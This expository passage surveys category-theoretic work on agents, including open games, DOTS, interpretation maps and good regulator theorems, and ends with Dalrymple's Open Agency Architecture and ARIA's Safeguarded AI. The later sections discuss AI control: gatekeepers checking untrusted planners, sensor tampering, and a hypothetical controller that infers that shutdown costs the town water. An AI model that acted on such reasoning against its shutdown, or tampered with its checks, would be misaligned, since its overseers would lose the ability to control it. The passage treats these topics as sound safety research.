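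In Smithe's proposal, an agent's model of the world is a Moore machine with probabilistic updates and a polynomial interface, and the agent is a controller for this model. He claims that the framework allows agents that manage other agents, through interfaces such as [p, q], and "meta-agents" that use active inference to change their own structure. He also wants to write goals as formal statements, so that a manager can pass a precise goal down to the agents below it. Formal goals address the concern about parts more directly than Cartesian frames do, because they specify what a part is supposed to achieve. A trained part may still pursue a different goal from the one its manager specifies, as with the subprogram that optimises for stairs.

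Smithe calls the paper an announcement of work in progress, and its appendices sketch the structures. The mathematics of changing interfaces is nevertheless an advance on the boundary difficulty, since a model no longer has to assume that an agent always has the same inputs and actions. But whoever writes the polynomial has to list every position in advance, which also fixes the set of possible wirings. An agent can get on a bicycle only if the polynomial already has terms for cycling. An agent's ability to express a change of structure also doesn't make the change trustworthy. A meta-agent that redesigns itself still has to decide whether to rely on the new version, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about that.

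### Games that compose and equilibria that someone must find

Jules Hedges and his co-authors developed open games, which are pieces of games with interfaces. Observations and moves travel forwards along the wires, and payoffs travel backwards. Matteo Capucci, Hedges and others later made open games part of a wider theory called categorical cybernetics. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics describes open games as "parametrised lenses weighted by selection functions". A lens is a pair of functions, one going forwards and one going backwards, and the parameters are the players' strategies. A selection function takes a rule that assigns a payoff to each move and returns the best moves. If the payoff is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it returns heads.

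In Matching Pennies, each player is a part with its own selection function. Joining the parts keeps only the pairs of moves in which each player's move is a best reply to the other's. The first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ, so in every pair one of them would rather switch. The game therefore has no equilibrium in definite moves, and the composition correctly returns the empty set. Randomised moves restore an equilibrium, but the general proof that one exists still needs a fixed-point theorem such as Kakutani's. The wiring gives the equation that the players' strategies must satisfy but does not solve it.

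The institute's stated mission is to develop theory and software for "governing systems that learn and make decisions". The institute does not claim there to have a general theory of embedded agents, but one of its projects concerns the boundary difficulty. In the project proposal, its researchers warn that AI systems making economic decisions in supply chains and markets may undermine the idea that agents are separate individuals. They plan to study the risks by building and simulating models. In another post on the institute's site, they admit that for some time they had handled iteration only semi-formally, although almost every application outside game theory needs it.

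### Comparing systems as well as joining them

DOTS, Libkind and Myers's general framework, has funding from a public programme on AI safety. They remark that people don't quite agree on what a system is and don't need to. Different problems call for different kinds of system, so they define what any theory of systems has to provide.

Their main tool is a double category, which has two kinds of arrow between the same objects. The objects are interfaces. One kind of arrow is an interaction, such as a wiring, and the other is a map that compares one interface with another. Systems sit on interfaces, and an interaction turns a system on one interface into a system on another. Maps between systems include steady states, the paths a system follows over time, and simplifications such as the parity model of a counter. The double category records when comparisons are compatible with interactions.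 If they are, one can compare the parts and then join the results.

Suppose a detailed model of the room also records the colour of its walls, which affects nothing. Forgetting the colour is a map from the detailed room to the simple one. In DOTS it follows, without a separate check of the loop, that forgetting the colour is also a map from the detailed room with its thermostat to the simple room with the same thermostat.

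The framework also shows why some simplifications fail. The thermostat needs only three labels to control the room: cold (17 or 18), mild (19) and warm (20 or 21). But these labels can't replace the five temperatures in a model of the room, because they don't determine the next label. When the heater is on, a room at 17 moves to 18 and stays cold, while a room at 18 moves to 19 and becomes mild. No update function on the three labels can match both cases, so the replacement isn't a map of Moore machines. Earlier theories based on operads allowed maps only between systems with the same interface, which ruled out maps from a room that outputs 18 to one that outputs "cold". DOTS allows maps between systems with different interfaces, so it can express the question of whether this simplification works.

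Libkind and Myers admit that one cannot always derive the behaviour of a whole from that of its parts. They suggest deriving what one can and then studying the difference. In the thermostat loop, the room settles at 21 with the heater always on and at 17 with it always off. A thermostat that always reads 21 settles at "off", and one that always reads 17 settles at "on". A steady loop would need "on" together with 21 or "off" together with 17, but the thermostat settles at the opposite setting in each case. So the parts' steady states are enough to show that the whole has none, but not that it repeats every eight steps. Spivak proved in 2015 that the steady states of the parts determine those of the whole in general, by a rule that amounts to multiplying matrices.

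The stated aim of DOTS is the modular design and compositional analysis of complex systems. Its examples include the decision processes that AI researchers use to model agents with incomplete information, but a chemical reaction network is as much a system in DOTS as an agent is. The framework also covers systems that share variables and whose interfaces are not divided into inputs and outputs, such as the resource sharers in Libkind's summit lecture. A comparative framework published in 2026 applies category theory to whole architectures for artificial general intelligence.

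### Counting states

Demski and Garrabrant observe that dualistic models require the agent to be larger than its environment. A wiring diagram doesn't require this, but it doesn't make the case where the agent is smaller than its environment any easier.

Suppose an agent has k possible states and the rest of the world has m, where both numbers are finite and m is at least 2. If every combination is possible, the whole world has k × m states. To represent the world completely, the agent would need a different state for each of them, but it has only k, so at least one of its states must stand for m or more states of the world. The thermostat has two states and the loop has ten, so one of the thermostat's states must stand for at least five states of the loop. If an agent has 30 bits of memory and the rest of the world has 40 bits, some memory state must stand for at least 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion)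 states of the world.

This argument concerns functions between finite sets, so choosing a different category of systems doesn't affect it. The argument need not apply to an agent with infinite memory, because pairs of whole numbers can be matched one-to-one with whole numbers. Wentworth's essay mentions a more realistic exception, a world with enough symmetry. Two twelve-hour clocks have 144 possible pairs of readings, but if they always agree, only 12 pairs occur, and either clock represents both perfectly. Wentworth doubts that this applies to anything like the atoms in the streets of New York.

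An agent must therefore throw away information. Maps of systems can test a proposed simplification, as they did for the three labels, but an agent may be too small to run the test on a detailed model of its world.

### Whether self-reference can wait

Most of the theories in this section describe interfaces, wiring and simplification first and leave agents that model themselves for later. Wentworth defended a similar order of work in his essay. He considered a traffic map of New York that recommends quiet roads, which then fill up because all its users follow the advice. The makers of the map could randomise their recommendations until they reached an equilibrium, but that leaves open which game the equilibrium belongs to. Wentworth expected that a theory of maps that don't refer to themselves would determine what counts as success for maps that do.

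Demski objected in the comments that self-reference may affect what kind of thing a belief is. Classical logic is a reasonable choice without self-reference, and one can treat most statements as true or false, but self-reference may require a different logic or a different notion of truth. He pointed out that reflective oracles use probability to avoid paradox, which may not be the same as using it to express uncertainty. Someone whose prediction would falsify itself has to randomise even if they aren't missing any fact, unlike someone who doesn't know how a coin landed. Demski thought one might find the right notion by studying the case without self-reference very carefully. But he worried that this case offers many tempting simplifications, some of which would be ruled out by thinking ahead about self-reference.

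Wentworth replied that the concern pointed to the right problem, though he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought that a missing interpretation would unify the two kinds, and that the key was throwing information away. In his example, which has no self-reference, someone rolls two dice, sees the result and wants to forget the total while remembering as much else as possible. If the dice show 3 and 5, they can pick a random pair for each of the other ten totals and remember only that the result was one of the eleven pairs, with each pair as likely as its total was before the roll. The memory then contains no information about the total, but forming it required a random choice. Randomising one's own beliefs can therefore be the best policy even when nobody else is reading them.

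The dice show that randomness can enter a theory of abstraction early, but they don't show that it is the same randomness self-reference requires. The behaviour of loops supports Demski's view. A theory of Moore machines can give every wire a definite value because each loop has a delay. Without a delay, a designer who wants every loop to have an answer must change what the wires carry or which operations may act on it. A theorist who had settled on definite values while studying thermostats would then have to start again.

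Later in the exchange, the two disagreed about time. Wentworth imagined the universe as a huge circuit and drew a box around one finite piece, which takes in information and makes a single decision. He expected this case to be much easier, and argued that people understood a good deal about what cats want long before they knew about evolution. Demski preferred to think of an agent as a flow through a fluid, which improves over time and need not be right at any particular moment. Moore machines can run for any length of time, as Demski wanted, but someone still has to decide where to draw the box. Another commenter asked Wentworth what justified his choice of boundary, since a tidy bedroom can seem more like part of a person's efforts than a startled reflex does. Wentworth answered that the box only roughly indicates which piece of the universe is under discussion, and that its edge is fuzzier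 where information comes in than where decisions go out.

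## Reading beliefs into a physical system

Having a boundary doesn't make part of the universe an agent. A rock has a boundary too, and rain falling on it changes what is inside. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start from a physical system whose workings are known and ask when an observer may ascribe beliefs to its states. Their idea resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent if this helps predict its behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor instead require the ascribed beliefs to be consistent, meaning that the beliefs must change as a rational person's would when the system's state changes.

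### The consistency condition

Let Y be the machine's set of states and S its set of inputs. To read the machine as a reasoner, an observer has to supply two things:

- The **model** is an imagined world with a set H of hidden states. It gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that the world moves from h to h′ and sends the machine the input s.
- The **interpretation map** ψ assigns a belief to each machine state. When the machine is in state y, the observer takes it to give the hidden state h the probability ψ(h | y).

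Together they determine what the machine in state y supposedly expects to happen next:

P(h′, s | y) = Σₕ ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h).

Adding this up over h′ gives P(s | y), the expected probability of the input s. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the input s can take the machine from y to y′,

P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) · ψ(h′ | y′) for every h′.

If P(s | y) is positive, dividing by it turns the condition into Bayes' rule, so the belief ascribed to the new state must be the old belief updated on the input. If P(s | y) is zero, both sides are zero and any new belief is allowed. Virgo and his co-authors call such an input subjectively impossible, although it may well occur.

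One of their examples is a machine that counts how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can read it as working out which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time. A count of k then stands for odds of 3ᵏ to 1 in favour of the first coin. At a count of 1, the probability of the first coin is 0.75. If another head arrives, Bayes' rule raises it to (0.75 × 0.75)/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9. This matches the machine's new count of 2, which stands for odds of 9 to 1.

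The condition doesn't depend on the machine's real surroundings, so the reading would still be consistent if the heads and tails came from a faulty doorbell. Virgo and colleagues intended this, because a reasoner's beliefs can be wrong even when they are consistent.

### A toggling machine read in two ways

A simpler version of the condition replaces probabilities with sets, so that ψ(x) is the set of environment states that the machine supposedly considers possible when it is in state x. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) justifies this version by imagining a person who knows only that the environment is in some set B. The person takes an action, receives an input, discards the members of B that could not have produced it, and works out which states the environment could move to from the rest. The belief ascribed to the machine's next state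 must include all of these states, but it may include others, because the person is allowed to forget.

Suppose a machine has two states, up and down, and switches between them at every step regardless of its input. A lamp alternates between red and green. At each step the machine receives the lamp's current colour as input, and then the lamp changes. Let "up" mean that the lamp is red and "down" that it is green. There are four cases to check.

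| Machine state and its belief | Input | Possible next colours | Next machine state and its belief | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up: {red} | red | {green} | down: {green} | Yes |
| up: {red} | green | none | down: {green} | Yes, because the input is subjectively impossible |
| down: {green} | green | {red} | up: {red} | Yes |
| down: {green} | red | none | up: {red} | Yes, because the input is subjectively impossible |

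The meanings can also be reversed, so that "up" means green and "down" means red. If the machine is up and receives green, the lamp turns red and the machine goes down, which means red. If it is down and receives red, the lamp turns green and the machine goes up, which means green. The other two inputs are subjectively impossible, so this reading passes as well.

Of the sixteen ways to assign a set of colours to each of the two states, four pass. One of the other two that pass assigns "red or green" to both states, and the other assigns the empty set to both. A reading that assigns only red to both states fails in the first row, where the lamp is green.

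The two informative readings ascribe conflicting beliefs about the lamp at every moment, and nothing in the machine gives a reason to prefer either. If the real lamp is green whenever the machine is up, the first reading ascribes certainty about the wrong colour at every step. Every input contradicts the ascribed belief, but the condition is still met because it allows any response to an input that is impossible under that belief.

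### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner rather than an agent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals using a standard decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions, sensor values, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. A solution is a rule π* that takes a belief about the hidden state and returns the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

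They consider Moore machines, as in the thermostat example, and write ω(m) for the output in state m. The machine has an interpretation as solving a given POMDP if it meets two conditions:

- The ascribed beliefs update consistently, now taking into account the effect of the machine's actions on the hidden state.
- The output is always the best action for the ascribed belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

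Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine together with the POMDP an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, which are part of the interpretation.

To show that such machines exist, they build one from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, and the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of the first. The machine takes one action if m is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise.

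How strict the second condition is depends on the rewards. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every action is optimal, and the condition requires only that states with the same belief have the same output. We could then read the toggling machine as an agent that tracks a lamp and has no preference between outcomes. Biehl and Virgo also point out that they assume exact Bayesian updating and start from a machine whose boundary is already given. They leave open how to find the machine in the physical world.

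### The good regulator theorem

The 2025 paper addresses whether success at a task implies having beliefs. Conant and Ashby (1970) made a similar claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. As Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, they counted a regulator as optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and showed that the simplest optimal regulators respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. He objects that this is a very weak notion of a model, since a regulator that just copied the state of a complex system would qualify. Despite its title, the theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, because a successful regulator may be more complicated than necessary.

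The new theorem has the following hypotheses:

- The agent is a Moore machine with a set X of states. In state x it takes the action r(x), then receives a sensor value s and moves to the state u(x, s).
- The environment has a set Y of states. Given its present state and the agent's action, it moves to a new state and sends the agent a sensor value.
- An observer chooses a **good set** G of pairs (x, y), which are the joint states that count as success.
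- There is a **regulating set** R of pairs. It is not empty, it lies inside G, and it is forward-closed, meaning that a joint system that starts in R stays in R.

The theorem requires only that time moves in steps and nothing is random. Under these assumptions, a good regulator has a consistent interpretation with the environment itself as the model. The belief ascribed to x is the set of all y such that (x, y) is in R, and the goal ascribed to x is the set of all y such that (x, y) is in G. In every state, the ascribed belief implies that the goal is met, and in at least one state the belief is not empty. Conversely, any agent with such an interpretation is a good regulator.

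The proof matches the two descriptions piece by piece. R lies inside G exactly when every belief lies inside the corresponding goal, and R is nonempty exactly when some belief is. R is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs meet the consistency condition, which requires that if y is possible according to the belief for x, then the next environment state is possible according to the belief for the agent's next state.

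The thermostat from the previous section illustrates the result. Suppose success means never having the heater on at 21 degrees or off at 17. The eight joint states that the thermostat and room cycle through form a regulating set. When the thermostat is on, the belief ascribed to it is that the room is between 17 and 20 degrees. When it is off, the ascribed belief is that the room is between 18 and 21. If the thermostat is on and reads 20, the room warms to 21 and the thermostat switches off. An ideal reasoner would then know that the room was at exactly 21, but the belief ascribed to "off" still covers anything from 18 to 21. The interpretation is consistent because forgetting is allowed.

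Virgo and colleagues distinguish being a model from having one. For Conant and Ashby, the regulator is a simplified copy of the system it regulates. In the new theorem, the regulator need not resemble its environment, as long as an observer can read its states as beliefs about that environment. Even when the good set concerns the agent's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature, the ascribed beliefs are about the environment.

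### The internal model principle

The internal model principle is control engineers' version of Conant and Ashby's idea. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo and colleagues connected this principle to interpretation maps. In March 2026, Jonty Male listed their paper in Moby-Dick's thread among those being discussed at a conference then taking place. This shows that agent foundations researchers are interested in the paper, but not that they have used it.

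The usual setting has an environment that nothing else influences, a plant (the thing to be regulated) and a controller that can observe the plant's complete state. Baltieri and colleagues separate the assumptions behind the principle. One is that the whole system, wherever it starts, eventually enters the target states and stays there. Another is that once the system is there, the controller runs on its own, meaning that its next state no longer depends on the plant. Then the controller is a model of the whole system, in the sense that parity is a model of a counter.

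The classical principle's conclusion that the controller models the environment alone requires a further assumption that each remaining environment state occurs with only one state of the plant and controller. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify. The assumption that the controller runs on its own is also strong. The thermostat violates it because it has to keep reading the temperature to know when to switch. The 2025 good regulator theorem doesn't need this assumption, so it applies to the thermostat.

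Baltieri and colleagues also proved that every model of the parity kind gives a consistent interpretation. For a counter that runs from 0 to 59, "even" stands for the belief that the counter shows one of the thirty even numbers. After a tick, the parity state is "odd", and every number the counter could show is odd. These beliefs never overlap, and the reasoner ignores its observations. But the thermostat's beliefs overlap between 18 and 20 degrees, and its readings affect what it does next, so interpretation maps cover more than the older notion of a model.

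### What category theory contributes

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor state their condition in a Markov category, a monoidal category whose arrows behave like random processes and whose objects can be copied and deleted. An arrow is deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the arrow on each copy. Rolling a die is not deterministic, because two copies of one roll always agree, while two separate rolls may differ.

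They use this language to prove that the one-step condition is enough for longer sequences. If a deterministic machine satisfies it, then after any series of inputs that the observer's model allows, the ascribed belief is correct given the whole series. For finite sets, one could prove this by writing out sums and applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. The categorical proof also covers continuous quantities such as temperature, which would otherwise need a separate argument with integrals.

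Baltieri and colleagues work in a Markov category in which a process gives a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. Their main theorem about beliefs also has an elementary proof, since it adds little to the parity example. Category theory is more useful in their definition of a map between systems. The whole system has no inputs, but the controller inside it does, so a map from the whole to the controller has to determine the controller's input from the whole system's present state. A rule that only translated inputs into inputs could not do this, so they borrowed a more flexible kind of map from categorical systems theory.

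The good regulator theorem itself uses only sets and functions. The paper includes a wiring diagram to show how agent and environment fit together, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The paper suggests that category theory would suit a larger project, studying every possible way of dividing a system into agent and environment.

### Do too many systems pass?

A doorstop is a good regulator by the definition above. It has one state, it keeps the door open, and an observer can ascribe to it a permanent belief that the door is in one of the regulating states. Virgo and colleagues raise this example themselves and reply that a theorem about every good regulator has to cover simple devices. Theirs does so by allowing trivial models, in which the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and admit that they still have more to work out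 about the difference.

This reply deals with doorstops but not with the toggling machine, whose two opposite readings are both informative. It also doesn't settle which system is the agent. The thermostat and the room are both Moore machines, so we can swap their roles and keep the same regulating set. At 17 degrees the room then supposedly believes that the thermostat is on, at 21 degrees it believes that the thermostat is off, and in between it is unsure. The theorem therefore allows either answer to the summit question of which controls the other.

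Virgo and colleagues accept this. In their view, the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the regulating set, so the resulting beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The system still restricts the choice, as the twelve failed readings of the toggling machine show. Virgo and colleagues mention ways to narrow it further, such as scoring the choices numerically or, for living things, taking the good set to be the states in which the organism still exists. Their position is reasonable for a theory of when talk of beliefs is permissible, but less helpful for finding out what a particular machine believes, because the answer is a list of permissible readings.

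The probabilistic condition can also be too strict. Suppose any input has some chance, however small, of sending the machine from any state to any other. The new belief then has to be the same whichever state the machine lands in, so only readings that ascribe one fixed belief to every state can meet the condition. A computer that ran a perfect Bayesian program but suffered very rare random faults of this kind would fail to meet it. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which would be closer to real hardware. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) continues this line of work by attributing goals and beliefs to random processes.

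### Beliefs about the agent's own machinery

In the good regulator theorem, an agent's beliefs are about its environment. Emmy also needs beliefs about herself, so one can fairly object that the theorem leaves out what makes her embedded. Baltieri and colleagues answer this objection best, with a controller that models the whole system, including itself. They describe the controller as embedded in what it models, citing *Embedded Agency*.

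This self-knowledge is slight, though. When the controller is in state c, the ascribed belief is that the whole system is in one of the remaining joint states in which the controller is in c. The belief therefore can't be wrong or uncertain about the controller's own state. The controller can't be unsure how it works, or compare itself with a redesigned version. Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the model is a map in the designer's description, not a mechanism inside the controller.

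The 2021 definition allows any set of hidden states, so an observer could also choose hidden states that include different possible designs of the machine. The 2021 paper, Biehl and Virgo's paper and the two 2025 papers contain no worked example of this.

The diagonal argument causes no trouble in these papers because the machine has no access to ψ. Suppose its builders label one of its states "I will help", and the machine refuses whenever it is in that state. An observer can read the state as the belief that it will refuse. But if the machine could look up the belief ascribed to it and do the opposite, the usual limit would apply again, and the only belief it could not falsify would be "help or refuse".

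## The Open Agency Architecture and the Safeguarded AI programme

An interpretation map causes no paradox as long as the machine cannot consult it. A safety engineer could deliberately create a similar separation by judging an AI's plans against a model of the world that leaves out the AI's own reasoning. The Open Agency Architecture takes this approach. It led to a £59 million British research programme that has funded many category theorists, but the architecture's designer set embedded agency aside and gave category theory a different role.

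### Checking a plan without trusting the planner

David "davidad" Dalrymple (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, wanted a way to use a very capable AI to end the period of acute danger from AI without the AI causing a disaster of its own. (Eric Drexler's open agency model, which has a similar name, also divides work among several AI systems but relies on varied critics and monitoring instead of formal proof.) Dalrymple's plan separates three jobs:

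- **Modelling.** People, with help from AI systems, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must and must not happen in it.
- **Planning.** A powerful AI searches for a policy that meets the specification in the model.
- **Acting.** The policy runs in the real world, but only after a separate program has checked it and people have approved it.

Suppose the task is to run a town's water supply. The model describes the pumps, the reservoir and the demand for water. The specification might require that the town have at most a 1% chance of running short this year. The policy decides when to run the pumps. The AI that finds the policy need not be trustworthy, because the checker only tests whether the policy meets the specification in the model. In the same way, anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8051, whoever suggested the factors. Dalrymple wants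 the AI's ability to affect how long the check takes but not whether the check's result is correct.

The plan depends on several hypotheses, which Dalrymple calls plausible. People must be able to understand a model accurate enough for the task. They must be able to write down conditions that make human survival likely if a policy meets them. Checking whether a policy meets those conditions must become practical soon enough to matter. He expects that if one of these hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

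This is convincing if the check turns out to be too slow, because then no policy would pass, but less so if the model leaves out something important. For example, a policy could pass every check in a model without earthquakes and still fail in an earthquake. Dalrymple once criticised a similar proposal by Stuart Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about real-world effects. He later came to think that people could make good enough models, but probably only if the models explicitly represent what their makers don't know.

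### What category theory is for

Most probabilistic models give each event a single probability, but Dalrymple's models use credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. For example, suppose engineers know from experience that the town's main pump breaks down on 1% of days. When it does, the town runs short of water with probability 50% if people are watering their gardens and 10% if they aren't. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely people are to be watering their gardens.

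The probability of a shortage on a given day is then 0.5% or 0.1%, depending on what people do. If they decide by tossing a coin, it is 0.3%, and other ways of deciding give the other values in between. The set is convex because it includes all these mixtures. The checker uses the worst value, so it accepts the policy if the specification allows a daily risk of 0.5% and rejects it if the limit is 0.2%.

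One can also chain these bounds. If the risk of a shortage is at most 0.5% each day, whatever happened the day before, then the risk of at least one shortage in two days is at most 1 − 0.995², or just under 1%. Category theorists describe such chaining with a monad, a general rule that combines two uncertain steps into one of the same type. According to Dalrymple, mathematicians had invented credal sets many times under different names, each version with some peculiar features. Category theory separated the shared idea from those features and connected it to existing model-checking methods.

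This contribution is real but modest. The arithmetic for the town's pump is easy without category theory, but the general rule is useful when a model has thousands of uncertain parts written by different people, who need to know that combining their bounds will give a valid bound for the whole.

Category theory is also meant to help people build the world model. In a comment on Dalrymple's 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, a reader doubted that anyone could check a policy against a realistic model, because the model would have far too many states. Dalrymple agreed that a checker would have to replace an infinite set of states with a finite set of coarser ones, and he expected AI systems to learn most of these simplifications. He thought the resulting bounds could still be valid for the detailed model, but if they were too loose to justify using the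 policy, it would stay in the box.

For the town's water supply, the modeller might divide the reservoir's level into ten bands. The bands don't record the exact level, so if the level is in the third band, the checker has to use the lowest level in that band. More bands give tighter bounds but take longer to check. This is a sensible way to deal with the difficulty of size, because Emmy doesn't need a perfect simplification if she can put a limit on the error it causes.

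Dalrymple added that he did not expect existing checking methods to scale well, and that the search for proofs would need powerful AI. This depends on a good compositional framework for world models, which he called "the hard part" and recommended working on first. So he gives category theory, or something like it, a central place in AI safety, but as a way to describe the world in which an AI acts.

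### Why the plan keeps a Cartesian boundary

In a footnote to the Open Agency Architecture post, Dalrymple discusses infra-Bayesian physicalism, an ambitious extension of the theory of credal sets that is meant to account for embedded agents. He considers something along these lines philosophically promising and probably necessary for the most ambitious kinds of alignment. But he decides against it for his own plan, which is meant as a stopgap while others work out the philosophy.

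One of his reasons is that he thinks treating embeddedness properly would probably be computationally harder than "just specifying a Cartesian boundary and associated bridge rules". Bridge rules connect the agent's inputs and outputs to events in the model. In the water example, they would link a particular number in the program to the reservoir's level and a particular command to the starting of a particular pump.

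His other reason is safety. He expects policies based on infra-Bayesian physicalism to choose actions for their consequences, without limit of scope, and to be aware of their own situation. A pump controller of this kind might infer that it runs on a computer, that people can switch the computer off, and that the town would then get less water. A controller with a Cartesian boundary cannot represent this unless the model includes the computer and the people.

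Demski and Garrabrant treat the Cartesian boundary as a false assumption that a theory of agents must drop. Dalrymple wants the AI's policy to work as if the assumption were true, because an AI that is ignorant of its own situation has fewer reasons to resist control. The two positions are compatible, since Demski and Garrabrant want to understand agents such as Emmy, while Dalrymple wants to get useful work done without building one.

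However, a boundary in a model doesn't create one in the world, so the controller's computer can still overheat and its sensors can still fail. Dalrymple includes the sensors in the world model, and says that checking a policy against the whole model already rules out tampering with them. This covers every method of tampering that the model describes, but not methods that the modellers never thought of.

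The post mentions one result on self-reference, a 2013 proof by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that a reasoner can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it gives up a little precision. Dalrymple notes that convex sets of probability distributions are the central concept there too, but his plan uses them to handle uncertainty about the environment.

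### An exchange about Cartesian boundaries

The hope that categorical systems theory would help with embedded agency did come up in a related discussion. In December 2022, Nardo's *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* proposed wiring many partial safety methods together into larger "assemblages". A commenter supported using wiring diagrams for this, perhaps in Myers's double-categorical theory of systems.

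In the next comment on *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, the commenter plans to summarise Myers's book for people in AI safety. The commenter, who is probably Nardo because the post ends with the same plan, thought the theory might be useful for embedded agency, especially for the problem behind Cartesian frames, which is how to describe a world that divides into agent and environment in more than one way.

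The answer was that the theory would also help people model the world "even with a naïve POMDP-style Cartesian boundary" between the modeller and the environment. The environment usually consists of parts that have their own states and interact locally, so a theory of composition is useful for describing it. This is also the position in Dalrymple's footnote. It gives a reason to use Myers's theory even if the hope for embedded agency comes to nothing, though it doesn't reject that hope.

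Other comments on the post show why composition alone doesn't make a system safe. Wentworth objected that most ideas for alignment fail in roughly the same hard cases, so combining them would leave those cases unsolved. Another comment gives an example involving self-reference, in which one tool lets people read an AI's internal state and another lets them change it. Each may be safe when only people use it, but an AI with access to both can read and rewrite itself. A wiring diagram could show that the AI has this access, and an engineer could then remove the wire, but someone first has to recognise that the combination is dangerous, which the types of the inputs and outputs don't reveal.

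### Trust that ends with people

The checker in Dalrymple's plan is itself a program, so something has to check it. This resembles Emmy's problem of trusting her successor. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, he answers that this doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because people can verify the checker by hand in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs.

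Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker in Dalrymple's plan verifies each step of a particular proof about a particular policy, whereas Emmy's problem was with proofs she had not seen.

The regress still has to stop with people. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the people who use Lean have to trust it for other reasons, and they have to trust the computer it runs on. Mathematicians and engineers routinely accept this kind of trust. The difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described arises when an agent must approve its successors without outside help, and Dalrymple's plan keeps people available to approve them.

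Showing the proof was a poor option for Emmy when her successor had to act quickly. Dalrymple's plan mostly avoids this problem by checking the whole policy before anyone uses it. The proof covers everything the policy would do in any situation the model allows, so nobody has to check its decisions one at a time. However, the AI cannot change the policy later without a new proof. Dalrymple also wants a shutdown timer, which gives people regular chances to change course.

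Some people in AI safety would say that this avoids the problem they care about. Dalrymple wrote that he wouldn't object to someone saying his plan would "route around the central problem", if the central problem is to build a system that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise, motivated by how little time he thought was left and how little progress theorists had made. He thought people would eventually need something more ambitious.

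A participant in the discussion replied that the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive real-world task requires, without killing anyone. On this view, Dalrymple could not leave the problem for later, because his own plan needs such a system. Dalrymple answered that the modelling stage would mostly bring together science that people already understand. The AI would come up with new engineering ideas in the planning stage, and the checker would test them against the model. This answer works well for designing a water system but less well for tasks that need new science, since the checker cannot test a plan against facts that the model doesn't contain.

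### From a blog post to a public programme

Dalrymple later became a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post, saying it was largely outdated by his thesis for the new programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits.

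He contrasts this with two common ways of testing AI models. In an evaluation, testers give a model a finite list of questions, and in red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Either can reveal that a model is unsafe, but a model that passes may still behave badly when a user puts it in a situation the testers never tried. The gatekeeper is supposed to give a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions.

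The thesis also explains why the programme needs a model of the world. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs cannot rule out physical harm, since whether a command to open a valve is harmful depends on what is behind the valve. People must be able to audit the model, because the guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple wants a language in which experts in different subjects can describe their own systems and combine the results, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model should change electricity demand in a power grid model.

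This is a practical form of the parts difficulty, and it explains why the programme hired category theorists. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page about the programme's theory teams, lists 22 projects. Myers's team, which included Libkind, Spivak and Owen Lynch, was to help experts and computers design models of an AI's surroundings that people could inspect. Capucci was to study how the logic used to describe a system relates to how the system is composed. Sam Staton's team, which included Di Lavore and Román, was to work on probabilities known only within bounds. The teams were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs.

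None of the project descriptions mentions embedded agency. Fernando Rosas's project comes close to the difficulty of size, since it concerns which variables and how much detail a world model needs, and what happens when a simplification leaks. Vanessa Kosoy's project on AI that learns from incomplete hypotheses uses infra-Bayesian ideas. But according to the page, the theory is meant to describe applications and safety requirements, against which others can later verify AI systems.

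The programme's practical aims are narrow too. Dalrymple hopes to show an improvement on existing methods in at least one limited area, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. The original thesis required bounds that are certain to hold, but a revised version allows a weaker guarantee for some of the work. Estimates may become correct only in the limit, provided that their makers also train them against deliberate attempts to find errors. At any given moment, such an estimate may still be wrong by an unknown amount.

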